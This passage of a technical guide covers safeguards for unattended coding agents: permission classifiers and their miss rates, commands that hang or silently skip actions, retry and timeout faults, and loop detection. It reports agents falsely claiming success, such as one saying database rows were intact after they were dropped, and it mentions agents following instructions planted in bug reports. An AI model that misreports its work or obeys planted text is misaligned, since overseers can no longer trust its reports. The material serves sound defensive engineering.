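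With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's explanation of the misses is more informative than the exact percentage. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as treating "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

### Comparison with human reviewers

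Anthropic considers auto mode clearly better than skipping permissions, but arguably worse than careful manual review. Few people review every prompt carefully, though. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, but people also pay less attention when they constantly approve prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue.

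In the August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so 110 would have passed both. The testers' attention also declined, with refusals falling from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

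Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had little at stake because the code was not theirs. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The separate 0.4% figure makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the result, and the gap is large enough that auto mode would probably still lead in a fairer test, though the size of its lead is less certain.

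Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users generally chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

The nightly job has no reviewer for auto mode to replace, but the experiment still gives the job's team a reason not to send each approval prompt to a maintainer's phone. A maintainer who is half asleep is unlikely to judge requests better than the testers did.

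### Outside tests and the value of a stated scope

Outside researchers have since got past automated approval in several products. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the checkers of Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code, let through most of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The same study then gave the checkers the same actions again with an explicit statement of the authorised scope:

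| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed with scope stated | Authorised actions blocked | Blocked with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The miss rates come from 24 actions for Claude Code, 84 for Codex and 35 for Qwen Code. They are much higher than the 11% in Anthropic's experiment, probably because the tasks differ. A clearly dangerous command looks wrong whatever the user asked for, but an out-of-scope action may be ordinary and wrong only because nobody authorised it. This fits Anthropic's account of its misses, in which the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action.

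A stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses fell sharply for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a second-stage review, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In one set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. Showing the checkers the tool outputs and the target's current state did not reduce misses overall.

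A team can apply the finding by writing a precise task. "Fix one bug and open a pull request" gives the classifier no explicit limits. A better version is: "Edit files only in this repository. Push only to a new branch whose name starts with `nightly/`. Open one pull request. Change no other branch and no deployment settings." The study did not test this exact method, because it added its scope statements to the requests sent to the checker. But in Claude Code, the classifier receives the task prompt as a user message, so the prompt is the natural place for the same information.

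### When a denial should fail the run

After a denial, the harness can stop the run or let the agent continue. Stopping gives the clearest signal and leaves the agent no chance to look for a way around the block, but it also means that a single wrong denial ends the run. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of the calls it checks, and the errors are independent, a run with 100 such calls has about a one-in-three chance of being stopped by mistake. At Gusto, which Anthropic presents as a customer example, about 10% of sessions included a classifier denial. If each denial ended the run, the maintainer would soon have many unfinished jobs to restart.

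An agent that continues after a denied action may recover by finding a permitted command that does the same work or by skipping a step it never needed. But it may also complete only part of the task and describe the result as finished, leaving the denial unnoticed in the log.

Repeated denials call for a limit, because they suggest that the agent is stuck or keeps pursuing something it shouldn't. According to Anthropic's engineering account, Claude Code terminated an unattended run after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total. According to the current documentation, however, when a `-p` run with no program to answer its prompts reaches either threshold, the action is not performed and the agent keeps working. A script based on the earlier account would wait for a failure signal that no longer comes. Joshi lists the right number of refusals as an open question, and neither of Anthropic's accounts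 includes evidence for 3 or 20.

The team therefore has to set its own limit. These lines could go into the wrapper immediately after it writes `result.json`:

```bash
denied=$(jq '.permission_denials // [] | length' "$out/result.json")
if [ "$denied" -gt 0 ]; then
  echo "$started: $denied denied, see $out/result.json" \
    >> "$base/denials.log"
fi
[ "$denied" -le 5 ] || fail "$denied actions denied"
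```

The limit of five is a starting point, and the team should adjust it after seeing a few weeks of normal runs. To stop an agent that keeps trying, a program would have to count the `permission_denied` messages in the event stream as they arrive.

Below the limit, the outcome check should decide whether the run succeeded. If the pull request contains a working fix, a denied attempt to install an unnecessary package does not make the run a failure. If the outcome check fails, the email should include the denials, because they may explain why. Some jobs, such as summarizing new bug reports, have no reliable outcome check. For that job, a denied call to the bug tracker should fail the run, just as a missing tracker does.

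A few denials should trigger an immediate alert even when the task succeeded. For example, if the agent tried to send the server's settings to an unknown address, the block prevented the damage, but someone still needs to find out why it tried. The agent may have followed an instruction planted in a bug report, and the next night's run may read the same report.

The log also helps the team notice changes in the harness, since a sudden rise in denials after an update may have nothing to do with the agent or its task. According to Anthropic, the release that introduced `--permission-prompts none` also began applying rules against reading certain files to the arguments of shell commands. A rule protecting a `build` folder then caused Claude Code to deny `npm run build` in every mode, and Anthropic reversed the change the next day. In November, a new check on messages containing the user's email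 address raised prompts that stopped scheduled runs. Six days later, Anthropic changed the check to cover fewer commands and refuse them without asking.

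## Tests of commands that ask a question nobody answers

Settings such as `--permission-prompts none` cover only the harness's own requests for approval. A command the harness has allowed can still stop to ask a question, such as "Are you sure you want to continue? [y/N]". *RECEIPT* (Yang et al.) tests what programs, harnesses and agents do when no reply comes.

### The return assumption

An agent usually treats a finished tool call as a finished action. Yang and colleagues call this the return assumption, which holds that every tool call returns within a bounded time and that the requested action is complete by then. A program that waits for a reply breaks this assumption by not returning in time, while a false return breaks it by returning status 0 without completing the requested action.

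One test task uses a database migration script that asks for confirmation before it rebuilds the database. When the harness left a terminal open with nobody typing, the script waited until a 30-second limit expired. When the harness closed the script's input, the script used its default answer, dropped the database and exited with code 0, which signals success. The agent then reported that the rows "are still present".

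### Closed input, an open pipe and an empty terminal

The harness controls what a program receives when it tries to read a reply. If the harness has closed the input or connected it to `/dev/null`, the program immediately receives "end of file", which means no data will come.

If the input is an open pipe, the program waits until the process at the other end writes something or closes it. A bug report on the Cursor coding editor's forum, *Agent shell hangs on rg invocations without an explicit path*, describes the same kind of stall in a command that asked no question. The search tool `rg`, given no path and no terminal, tried to search its standard input instead of the current directory and waited for data that never came.

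With a terminal, the program has reason to expect a person at the keyboard, so it asks and waits.

Yang and colleagues ran 158 invocations of 77 programs under these conditions. Each invocation opens a confirmation, password prompt, menu, set-up wizard, text editor, interpreter or pager (a program that shows long text one screen at a time). Each ran three times per condition with an eight-second limit, and the researchers then checked separately whether the requested action had happened. The totals differ mainly because the 33 Windows invocations were not run in the terminal condition.

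| Outcome without a reply | Closed input | Open pipe | Empty terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Failed with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completed normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 156 | 157 | 125 |

A command that asks a question at a terminal where nobody is typing almost always stalls. Closing the command's input prevents most stalls, and in just over half of the invocations it produces an error, which is what an unattended job needs. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines* recommends that programs prompt only at a terminal and otherwise fail with a message that names the missing option.

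Of the 156 invocations, 18 skipped the action and returned 0, and 12 went ahead without the confirmation. Together these are nearly a fifth of the total. Confirmations and menus accounted for 15 of the 18 skipped actions. Password prompts were safer in this respect, since 26 of 32 failed with an error and none skipped the action and returned 0.

Fourteen invocations hung even with closed input, including five that opened editors and four that requested credentials. Some programs can still prompt when input is closed because they open the terminal directly. In *disable interactive prompting*, a message to the Git mailing list, Alfonso (2017) described a `git push` that asked for a username even though its standard input came from `/dev/null`.

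### How closed input hides a failure

`docker system prune` deletes stopped containers, unused networks and other leftovers. It lists what it will remove and asks for confirmation. With closed input, it removed nothing and returned exit code 0, which signals success. Suppose the nightly agent runs this command to free disk space before the tests. It sees the 0 and starts the tests, which fail because the disk is still full. The agent may then spend the rest of the night looking for a fault in the code.

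`rm -i` returns 0 with closed input by design. GNU's manual page *rm* specifies that if the response is not affirmative, the program silently skips the file "without failing". That makes sense for a person who knows they answered no, but `rm` treats end of file as a no too. The agent may not even know that it used `-i`. In one of the test tasks, an alias on the machine turned a plain `rm` into `rm -i`.

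`ssh-keygen` creates a login key and asks for a passphrase to protect it. OpenSSH's *ssh-keygen(1)* allows an empty passphrase, which leaves the key unprotected. With closed input, the program continued without an answer and wrote a key with an empty passphrase. An unattended job may need such a key, but if the task called for a protected one, a check that only looked for the file would still pass.

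### How eight harnesses launch commands

Yang and colleagues connected eight harnesses to a scripted stand-in for the model and recorded how each launched a shell command on Linux. When a person starts the harness from a terminal, the results vary:

| Harness | Input for the command | What happens to a command that keeps waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | Moves to the background after 120 seconds |
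| Codex | Closed | The tool call returns after 10 seconds |
| OpenCode | Closed | Terminated after 120 seconds |
| Gemini CLI | A terminal of its own | Terminated after 300 idle seconds |
| mini-SWE-agent | The user's terminal | Killed after 30 seconds |
| Goose | Closed, but the user's terminal is reachable | No limit |
| Aider | A terminal of its own | No limit |
| Terminus 2 | A persistent terminal session | No limit |

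When no terminal is attached, as under a scheduler, every harness except Terminus 2 closes the input of an ordinary command, so the nightly job is more likely to skip an action than to stall. The team should rehearse the job through the scheduler, because in mini-SWE-agent a command that waits for an answer when a developer runs the job by hand may return 0 without acting when the scheduler runs it.

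*Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI* (Zahavi and Wotherspoon, 2025) presented Google's terminal support as a way for users to run editors and other interactive commands without leaving the program, which helps only if a user is there.

Claude Code normally runs commands with closed input, but it supplies an open pipe if the command contains a here-document, a block of text written into the command itself. If such a command asks a question, it can be left waiting for an answer. In the production sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, 18.5% of 34,891 Bash calls contained a here-document.

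Claude Code also sets the variable `GIT_EDITOR` to `true`, a program that does nothing and reports success. When Git would normally open an editor for someone to approve a change, it runs `true` instead, gets the text back unaltered and continues. In the test, `git rebase -i`, which rewrites a branch's history, merged one commit into another without confirmation and exited with status 0.

A command can also fail to return without asking a question. On Windows, a 150-second job that a Claude Code subagent had started in the harness's background mode was killed within six seconds of the subagent finishing, and the agent received no notice. Codex stopped a 100-second foreground command after 10 to 14 seconds, but its agent described the command as "still running".

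### Waits in recorded runs

Yang and colleagues searched 89,047 public records of agent runs, mostly attempts at programming benchmarks, to find out how often agents meet these questions. They found 1,345 calls that waited for input. Corepack's question about downloading pnpm accounted for 339 of them, and Git accounted for 127, including requests for passwords, usernames and host keys (which identify a server).

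The waits affected at most about 1.5% of runs, and fewer if some runs had more than one. This figure depends as much on the harnesses as on the commands, because a harness that closes input turns most potential waits into errors or skipped actions, which aren't counted.

In records from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, 0.7% of calls were recorded as still unfinished when the harness checked, among harnesses that ran commands through pipes, and 8.5% of runs contained at least one such call. For harnesses with a persistent terminal session like that of Terminus 2, the figures were 6.0% and 56.1%. These calls include slow commands as well as commands waiting for an answer.

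The researchers also replayed 123 distinct waits for input from that benchmark in their original containers, and 70 waited again. Closing the input ended all 70, and 41 of the commands then returned 0. Of those 41, 12 had not done their work, and another 6 had printed a failure message, but a pipe in the command line hid the failing status. So 18 of the 70 stalls, about a quarter, became silent failures. The replay is better evidence of this than the catalogue, because agents had chosen these commands while doing other work.

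The production evidence is narrower, coming from 107 interactive Claude Code sessions by six developers who build a commercial document-review agent. The harness ended 81 of the 52,953 shell calls at a time limit. Two annotators agreed that 27 of these were loops the agent had written to wait for a build, a test pipeline or a background task. The agents also issued 2,910 commands only to check whether a process was still running.

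Those 2,910 commands suggest that agents spend effort recovering information that a person would get by glancing at the screen. The timeouts don't show how often a command skipped its action and returned 0, because such a command never times out. Nobody has yet measured that rate in everyday work.

### Detecting a wait while the command runs

A harness could avoid the problem if it could predict which commands would wait for input. Yang and colleagues tried to do this with rules, statistical classifiers and language models, using a collection of 4,855 commands. On programs absent from the training data, the best predictor reached an average precision of 0.477 for waits at a pipe and 0.395 for waits at a terminal, where 1 would be perfect. Hand-written rules recognised only about a quarter of 434 waits in the Terminal-Bench records, so a team that lists such commands from memory will probably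 miss many too.

Their tool, also named RECEIPT, watches the running command instead. It keeps the input open, so that a program with a question waits instead of taking a default. Ten times a second, it reads from the operating system what each thread of the command is doing. It reports a wait when four conditions hold:

1. The thread has stopped in a system call (a request to the operating system) that waits for data, such as `read` or `poll`.
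2. The call is waiting on the pipe or terminal through which the harness supplies input.
3. The call is not also waiting on something that another party could supply, such as a network connection.
4. This continues for one second, during which the command prints nothing and uses almost no processor time.

The third condition excludes a server that is waiting for its next request rather than for a person, and the fourth excludes a command that is computing silently. When the command runs in a terminal, the tool also reads the terminal's settings to tell whether the program is waiting for a line of text, a single key or a password that should not appear on screen.

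The tool result then includes the name of the waiting program and its last line of output, which is usually the question. It also shows whether RECEIPT stopped the command and marks anything the command did earlier as unverified. The agent can run the command again with a suitable option or report that it cannot answer the question.

In the test at a terminal, RECEIPT reported 102 of 120 prompting invocations, typically after 1.1 seconds, and raised no false alarm on 119 other commands. Of the 18 it did not report, 15 never waited when launched this way. The three waits it missed were all `npm` commands that drew a moving progress symbol while they waited. Two methods that looked for prompts in the output found about two-thirds of the invocations. A rule that stopped any command after one second of silence was as fast as RECEIPT, but it also stopped 82 of the 119 other commands.

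A persistent terminal needs a further safeguard, because the agent may already have sent its next command when the question appears. In the migration task, Terminus 2 typed a queued `cd ..` into the script's confirmation prompt, and the script rebuilt the database. RECEIPT holds such keystrokes until the agent has seen the question. The researchers checked this procedure with software that tries every possible order of events in a model of the system. Of the seven faulty orders they had defined, the model allowed five without the safeguards and none with them.

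### The effect on agents' work

Yang and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks to measure the effect of an unanswered question. The two tasks in a pair differ only in whether a command prompts for confirmation before it acts. In one cleanup task, `find` deletes temporary files directly, and in the paired task it prompts for confirmation before deleting each file. A script hidden from the agent checks the final state.

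Five open-weight models each attempted 15 of the traps three times in mini-SWE-agent, for 225 runs per condition. One condition used RECEIPT's detector but gave the agent only a one-line notice that the harness had interrupted the command.

| Condition | Successes | False successes | Median run time | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 |
| Empty terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 |
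| Interruption with a short notice | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 |
| RECEIPT's full report | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 |

Leaving a terminal open had little benefit over closing the input, but it doubled the median run time and more than doubled token use. Compared with closed input, the full report led to 23 more successes and 25 fewer false successes. In every condition, about 40 runs neither succeeded nor claimed success. The report therefore seems mainly to have replaced false claims with completed work, rather than just making the agents more willing to admit failure.

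The traps reduced completions even for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a capable model relative to the others in the set. Under closed input, it completed all 45 runs that had no trap but only 33 of the 45 that had one. Adding an instruction to verify the goal before finishing did little to make up for the missing information about what the command had done. Completions rose to 35, and false successes fell only from six to five.

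It is less clear how much the report's wording adds to the interruption itself. Compared with the short notice, the full report reduced false successes by an estimated 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 11.1. Yang and colleagues also ran three models that they used for a ranking but left out of these totals. With all eight models included, the full report had 270 successes and 18 false successes in 360 runs, the short notice had 264 and 26, and closed input had 219 and 67. The full report still did clearly better than closed input, but most of the gain in successes came from detecting and interrupting the wait.

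The models' ranking depended on the input. Llama-3.3-70B ranked seventh of eight with closed input and third at an empty terminal. A team that picks a model from a leaderboard may get one that suits the leaderboard's harness better than the team's own.

All eight models belong to older open families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The strongest current models could have much lower false-success rates, since they may notice a skipped action more often or choose command options that avoid the question. The results for programs and harnesses should apply to newer models more readily than the results for agents, because what `rm -i` returns does not depend on the model.

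The researchers also designed every trap so that the question came before the requested action. They found no such case among the 28 public benchmark tasks in which waits recurred. The 34 false successes in 225 runs show that such a question can lead to false success, but they are little evidence of how often one occurs. The same team built the detector and the tasks, so the tasks might have favoured the detector. To limit this, the team fixed the detector's design before writing the last ten pairs. In Terminus 2, RECEIPT then completed all ten of those traps, and all 25 overall, compared with 17 for the unmodified harness. Each of these tasks ran only once per condition.

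### Preventing the question and checking the effect

The nightly job uses Claude Code, which closes the input of most commands and has no such detector in the tested version. The job's team can prevent most questions by giving the answers in advance.

| Command | Form that avoids the question | Effect to check |
|---|---|---|
| `docker system prune` | Add `-f` | The stopped containers have gone |
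| `rm -i old.log` | `rm -f old.log` | The file no longer exists |
| `ssh-keygen` | Add `-f` with a new filename and `-N` with the passphrase | The key rejects an empty passphrase |
| `apt-get dist-upgrade` | Add `-y` and the two `dpkg` options below | The expected versions are installed |
| `git push` over HTTPS | Set `GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT=0` | The remote branch has the new commit |

These options have side effects. `rm -f` ignores files that do not exist, so it returns 0 for a misspelled name. Other users on the machine can see a passphrase passed with `-N` in the list of running processes, a risk clig.dev raises for any secret in a command-line option. An option that answers yes to everything removes a safeguard. The migration script asked its question because a rebuild would destroy data, and for a question like that the team should want the script to refuse and report an error.

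An unattended package upgrade on Debian Linux needs several settings because different programs ask questions. The Debian Handbook's *Automatic Upgrades* combines `-y` for the package manager, `--force-confdef` and `--force-confold` for choices about configuration files, and `DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive` for questions from debconf, the configuration system. Some packages' own scripts can still ask questions. For these, the handbook suggests redirecting input from `/dev/null` or supplying endless empty lines, but warns that neither method is completely reliable.

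According to Debian's *debconf.7*, setting `DEBIAN_FRONTEND` to `noninteractive` makes debconf use the default answer to every question rather than fail, and a team that needs a different answer must store it beforehand. None of the eight harnesses set this variable, or `CI`, which many tools treat as a sign that nobody is present.

The team can add these lines to the wrapper before it starts Claude Code:

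```bash
export CI=1
export DEBIAN_FRONTEND=noninteractive
export GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT=0
export GIT_SSH_COMMAND='ssh -o BatchMode=yes'
export GIT_PAGER=cat
export GIT_EDITOR=false
```

With `GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT=0`, a push that lacks credentials fails instead of prompting for them. `BatchMode` does the same for SSH prompts, such as whether to trust an unknown server. Setting `GIT_EDITOR` to `false`, a program that always reports failure, makes Git stop where it would otherwise accept unedited text. The agent can still supply a commit message with `-m`.

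A variable set on its own line needs `export` to reach Git. Pohorelsky (2021), in *GIT_TERMINAL_PROMPT environment variable isn't honored properly*, left it out, and Git kept asking for a username. A harness may also replace a value, as Claude Code might with `GIT_EDITOR`, so the team should have the agent print these variables once from inside a tool call.

Environment settings will not catch everything. When Yang and colleagues applied the settings of all eight harnesses together to the 70 waits that recurred, they prevented 30. For commands that matter, the job therefore needs to check the effect straight away. The outcome check at the end of the run would also notice a missing commit, but by then the agent has stopped and can't repair it. The team could give the agent this small script and allow it in place of `git push`:

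```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# push-branch: push the current commit and confirm that it arrived
set -uo pipefail
branch=$1
commit=$(git rev-parse HEAD) || exit 1
timeout 2m git push origin "HEAD:refs/heads/$branch" || exit 1
remote=$(timeout 1m git ls-remote origin "refs/heads/$branch" | cut -f1)
if [ "$remote" != "$commit" ]; then
  echo "Push returned 0, but $branch does not have $commit" >&2
  exit 1
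fi
```

If the commit has not arrived, the agent gets an error describing the problem while it still has time to act. The script cannot verify that `origin` is the right repository, so the final outcome check is still necessary.

Checking effects also catches commands that change before they reach the program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the commands that agents wrote with what the receiving programs got. In production sessions on Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. One cause was a component of Git Bash that merges pairs of backslashes. In 80.7% of the cases where backslashes changed, the wrong action ran without any reported error. An agent can't find the change by rereading its command in the log, because the log shows the command as the agent wrote it.

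Some work needs a program that stays open and takes several replies, such as a debugger or a database session. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) tested an agent that could run only separate, one-off commands. The agent failed all four attempts at every task that depended on state inside a running process. Two kinds of task failed silently. The agent wrote a file in the wrong place in one because it lost its working directory between commands, and wrote an empty file in the other because it lost an environment variable. It passed the tasks whose state it could keep in a file, a database or a running server. A team can often redesign a job that way, for example by having the agent write its database commands to a script file and run the whole file in one call.

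## Fault tests of time limits, retries and repeated actions

A run can stall even when no command is waiting for an answer. The model provider may be overloaded or unresponsive, the harness may keep retrying a request that cannot succeed, or the model may repeat one action for hours. Outages are rarely predictable, so the practical way to test how a harness handles them is to cause them on purpose.

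Joshi ran fault tests on Crewroom using a relay, a small program placed between the harness and the model provider. The relay could delay a reply, cut it off or return an error. In some tests, a script also replaced the model. Joshi built Crewroom, wrote the tests and scored the results without a second rater, and most scenarios ran only one to three times. The faults Joshi found are credible because a builder has little reason to invent them, but the passes are weaker evidence.

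### Retries inside retries

The part of Crewroom that sends requests tried three times before it reported a failure. The main loop then waited and began another round, up to six rounds in total. When the relay answered every request with an overload error, Crewroom sent 18 requests over about 260 seconds before it gave up. The count on screen never passed "2 of 10" because it restarted with each round, and the log recorded only three attempts.

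Each additional layer of retries multiplies the total. If a scheduler restarted the failed nightly job twice, the same outage could produce 3 × 18 = 54 requests.

Joshi's rule treats everything from the first failure until the next answer as one failure episode. Each episode has one stated limit on time and attempts, and it ends when either runs out. Only one layer of the harness should retry. Crewroom had limits, which is why it stopped at 18 requests, but two of its layers retried. It also displayed the wrong limit. The screen showed that retries would continue for ten minutes, but the run ended about five minutes before that.

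The nightly job's 90-minute limit covers all retries, but it is too long to be the only limit on them. With a shorter retry limit, a job that hits an outage at two o'clock could fail within ten minutes, leaving time for a second attempt before the maintainer arrives.

A limit must also cover the loop that can repeat indefinitely. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call models or tools without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, Bisheng, the code kept calling the model as long as it returned tool calls, without counting the rounds. The code's `break` statement ended only an inner loop. The tool finds only loops visible in source code, so 68 is a minimum.

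### Overload, rate limits and spent quotas

How long the harness should wait before retrying depends on why the provider refused the request. An overloaded service may recover in seconds. A short rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send in a given period, usually clears in about a minute. A spent quota may not reset for days. All three can produce the same HTTP status code, so the harness also has to read the rest of the error.

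| Failure | How to recognise it | Response in an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The error describes the service as overloaded | Retry after a few seconds, with longer waits each time |
| Short rate limit | The provider asks for a wait of a minute or less | Wait for the stated time, then retry |
| Spent quota | The error mentions a daily or weekly limit, or a distant reset | Stop and report the reset time, if the provider gave one |
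| Bad credential | Status 401 or 403 | Stop and name the credential |

Sorting errors by their wording is fragile. Joshi gives the example of "Weekly limit, try again in two days", which a simple rule can mistake for a short rate limit because of a phrase in the message. The harness then spends several minutes retrying a request that cannot succeed for two days. Joshi recommends testing the rules on real error messages saved from each provider.

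Crewroom handled a short rate limit correctly. In all three runs, it waited the 60 seconds that the relay specified, sent one more request and received its answer. However, it reported the limit as the service being "busy", the same word it used for overload. A maintainer who read that word in an email would not be able to tell an outage from a job that sends requests too quickly.

### Slow models and dead providers

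Some models reason for minutes before they send any text. During that time, the harness receives nothing, just as it would if the provider had failed. A short time limit will therefore interrupt some working models, and a long one will delay the discovery of a dead connection.

In six of Joshi's runs, the relay paused a reply for 60 seconds. Crewroom kept waiting and received the reply every time. Joshi found a 30-second limit in some other products. A harness with that limit would have abandoned all six requests and paid to generate the same reasoning again.

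Joshi suggests separate limits for the wait before the first data and for gaps between later pieces, with longer limits for models that reason silently. Some providers also send heartbeats, small messages that keep arriving during a long silence. The harness can count these as activity, but they show only that the connection works, so the run still needs an overall deadline. For failures when nobody is present, Joshi suggests a deadline of an hour or more to give the service time to recover, compared with about ten minutes when someone is watching.

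Crewroom's deadline worked in a test with a simulated clock. In a real-time test with a provider that sent no data, its non-interactive mode printed nothing for 300 seconds, then reported that it was reconnecting. It was still running when the test ended at 1,000 seconds. An hour-long deadline would leave the nightly job only 30 minutes, so the team should choose the deadline and the job's time limit together.

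### Commands that outlive their timeout

A time limit on a command is useful only if it stops the command. In a test run once, Joshi gave a command a three-second limit. Crewroom told the model that the command had "timed out after 3s", but the command kept running, finished its work and held the turn open for 45 seconds. In another test, run three times, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Each time, Crewroom immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command ran to the end and Crewroom then exited with status 0.

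False reports like these can lead an agent to do damage. If the agent believes a database reset has timed out, it may start another while the first is still running.

Processes started by tools can also outlive the whole run. In 15 of 88 non-interactive Crewroom runs, some were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted. A leftover process could hold a port or lock a file that the next night's tests need, and the failure would then appear in a run that did not cause it.

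The usual cause is that a shell command starts other processes, and stopping the shell leaves them running. A harness can avoid this by stopping the command's whole process group, the set of related processes that the operating system can signal together. It can also move a slow command to the background, as long as it notifies the model of the move and later reports how the command ended.

The team can test its own harness by having the agent run `sleep 60; touch still-ran` with a five-second limit. If `still-ran` appears a minute later, the limit did not stop the command. Running the nightly job in a container stops leftover processes more reliably, because Linux kills every remaining process in a container when its main process exits.

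### Recording why a run ended

A harness can stop for many reasons, including a finished task, a spending limit, a provider that doesn't respond or a repeated action. Joshi counted 62 points at which Crewroom's main function could leave or restart its loop. If the reason is recorded separately at each point, it is easy to miss one. Joshi's rule requires every turn to end with exactly one recorded reason. One way to enforce this is to have every exit call the same function.

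Crewroom defeated the rule's purpose in one test. The script standing in for the model ended a reply without the usual end-of-message marker. Crewroom stored the text it had received as a complete answer and exited with status 0. The nightly job's schema check would probably catch a reply cut off this way, but a job that saves plain text would not.

Vague records also make faults hard to investigate later. Over about three weeks of one person's use, Crewroom logged 43 error messages with no code to identify their cause, so Joshi could not explain them.

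### Detecting repeated actions

A model that keeps repeating an action can use up a run's whole budget while every part of the harness works normally. Limits on turns and spending eventually end such a run, and a repetition detector is meant to catch the problem sooner.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple repetition detector that compares each tool call with the one before. After five consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments, the harness inserts a reminder to try something else. After eight identical calls that all fail, it ends the run and records a dedicated stop reason. Identical calls that succeed never end the run, and neither do calls that the harness refuses for lack of permission. One different call resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two failing commands can continue until it reaches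 the limit of 300 steps. The study used the same detector in every experiment, so its results cannot show whether the detector helped.

The detector tested in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) can also catch repeats that are further apart. In one run, the model made the same call twice, seven turns apart, without editing any code in between, and the harness prompted it to change its approach. The detector also checks for repeated errors and for repeated reading without an edit.

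Lewis tested this detector as part of a package that also shortened old tool results and corrected some predictable command mistakes. With a small context window of 20,480 tokens, the package raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the model solved 101 tasks with the package and 102 without it. Most of the gain therefore probably came from saving context space, not from the detector. Lewis leaves a separate test of the detector to future work and gives no false-alarm rate. The detector reported a stall in 31 of 169 runs on one benchmark and 153 of 316 on another, so a team can't assume that fixed thresholds will trigger equally often on its own tasks.

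Whether a repeated call is a fault depends on its result. If the nightly agent checks a test pipeline every two minutes, the calls are identical, but one will eventually show that the tests have finished. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a repeat as a loop only if the same call returns the same result. For the small model Qwen3-8B, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new, so a detector that ignored results would have flagged all of those by mistake.

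Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in all six models that Chen and colleagues compared, with average failure rates of 59.5% and 33.4%. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so stopping the loops might not prevent the failures. In one experiment, a blocker refused exact repeats and returned the earlier result instead. This reduced the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%.

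Long unattended runs are especially prone to loops because the harness has to summarise their history to fit the context. Summarising raised the share of Qwen3-8B runs with loops from 29.0% to 57.3%. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of the model's latest call, the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when they kept it. Adding a list of past actions to the summaries did not reduce loops over whole runs. Training the model on its own loops cut the share of runs with loops to 6.1%, but a team that uses a commercial model usually can't do that.

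Reminders have worked better in one narrow setting. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an open model that runs steps of a DNA-sequencing analysis and tends to repeat a tool call after finishing. A reminder to write the summary fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops continued until they reached the limit on calls. In these cases the model had already done the work and only had to stop, which is easier than finding a new approach to a task it has failed to complete.

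For the nightly job, a sensible loop detector would compare both calls and results, send one reminder, and end the run only if the same failure continues. The job still needs the limits of 80 turns and $10 to stop loops the detector misses.

### Resuming after a killed run

If the server restarts while the agent is opening its pull request, the job may repeat an action that already happened, whether it starts over or continues from its saved history.

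*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured the harm agents did while recovering from errors in recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. The agents wrote blocks of code that made several changes, and some blocks failed partway through. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the estimate is 24.6%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated a change that had already been made. The others deleted user data or made a new, incorrect change, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, so detecting repeated calls is not enough to make recovery safe.

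A log helps if the harness writes to it before each action that changes something. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, distinguishes three cases after a crash:

1. The log has no entry for the action. The action never started, and the agent can perform it.
2. The log has an entry, and the system can prove that it had not yet sent the request. The agent can perform the action.
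3. The system may have sent the request. The outcome is unknown until someone or something checks.

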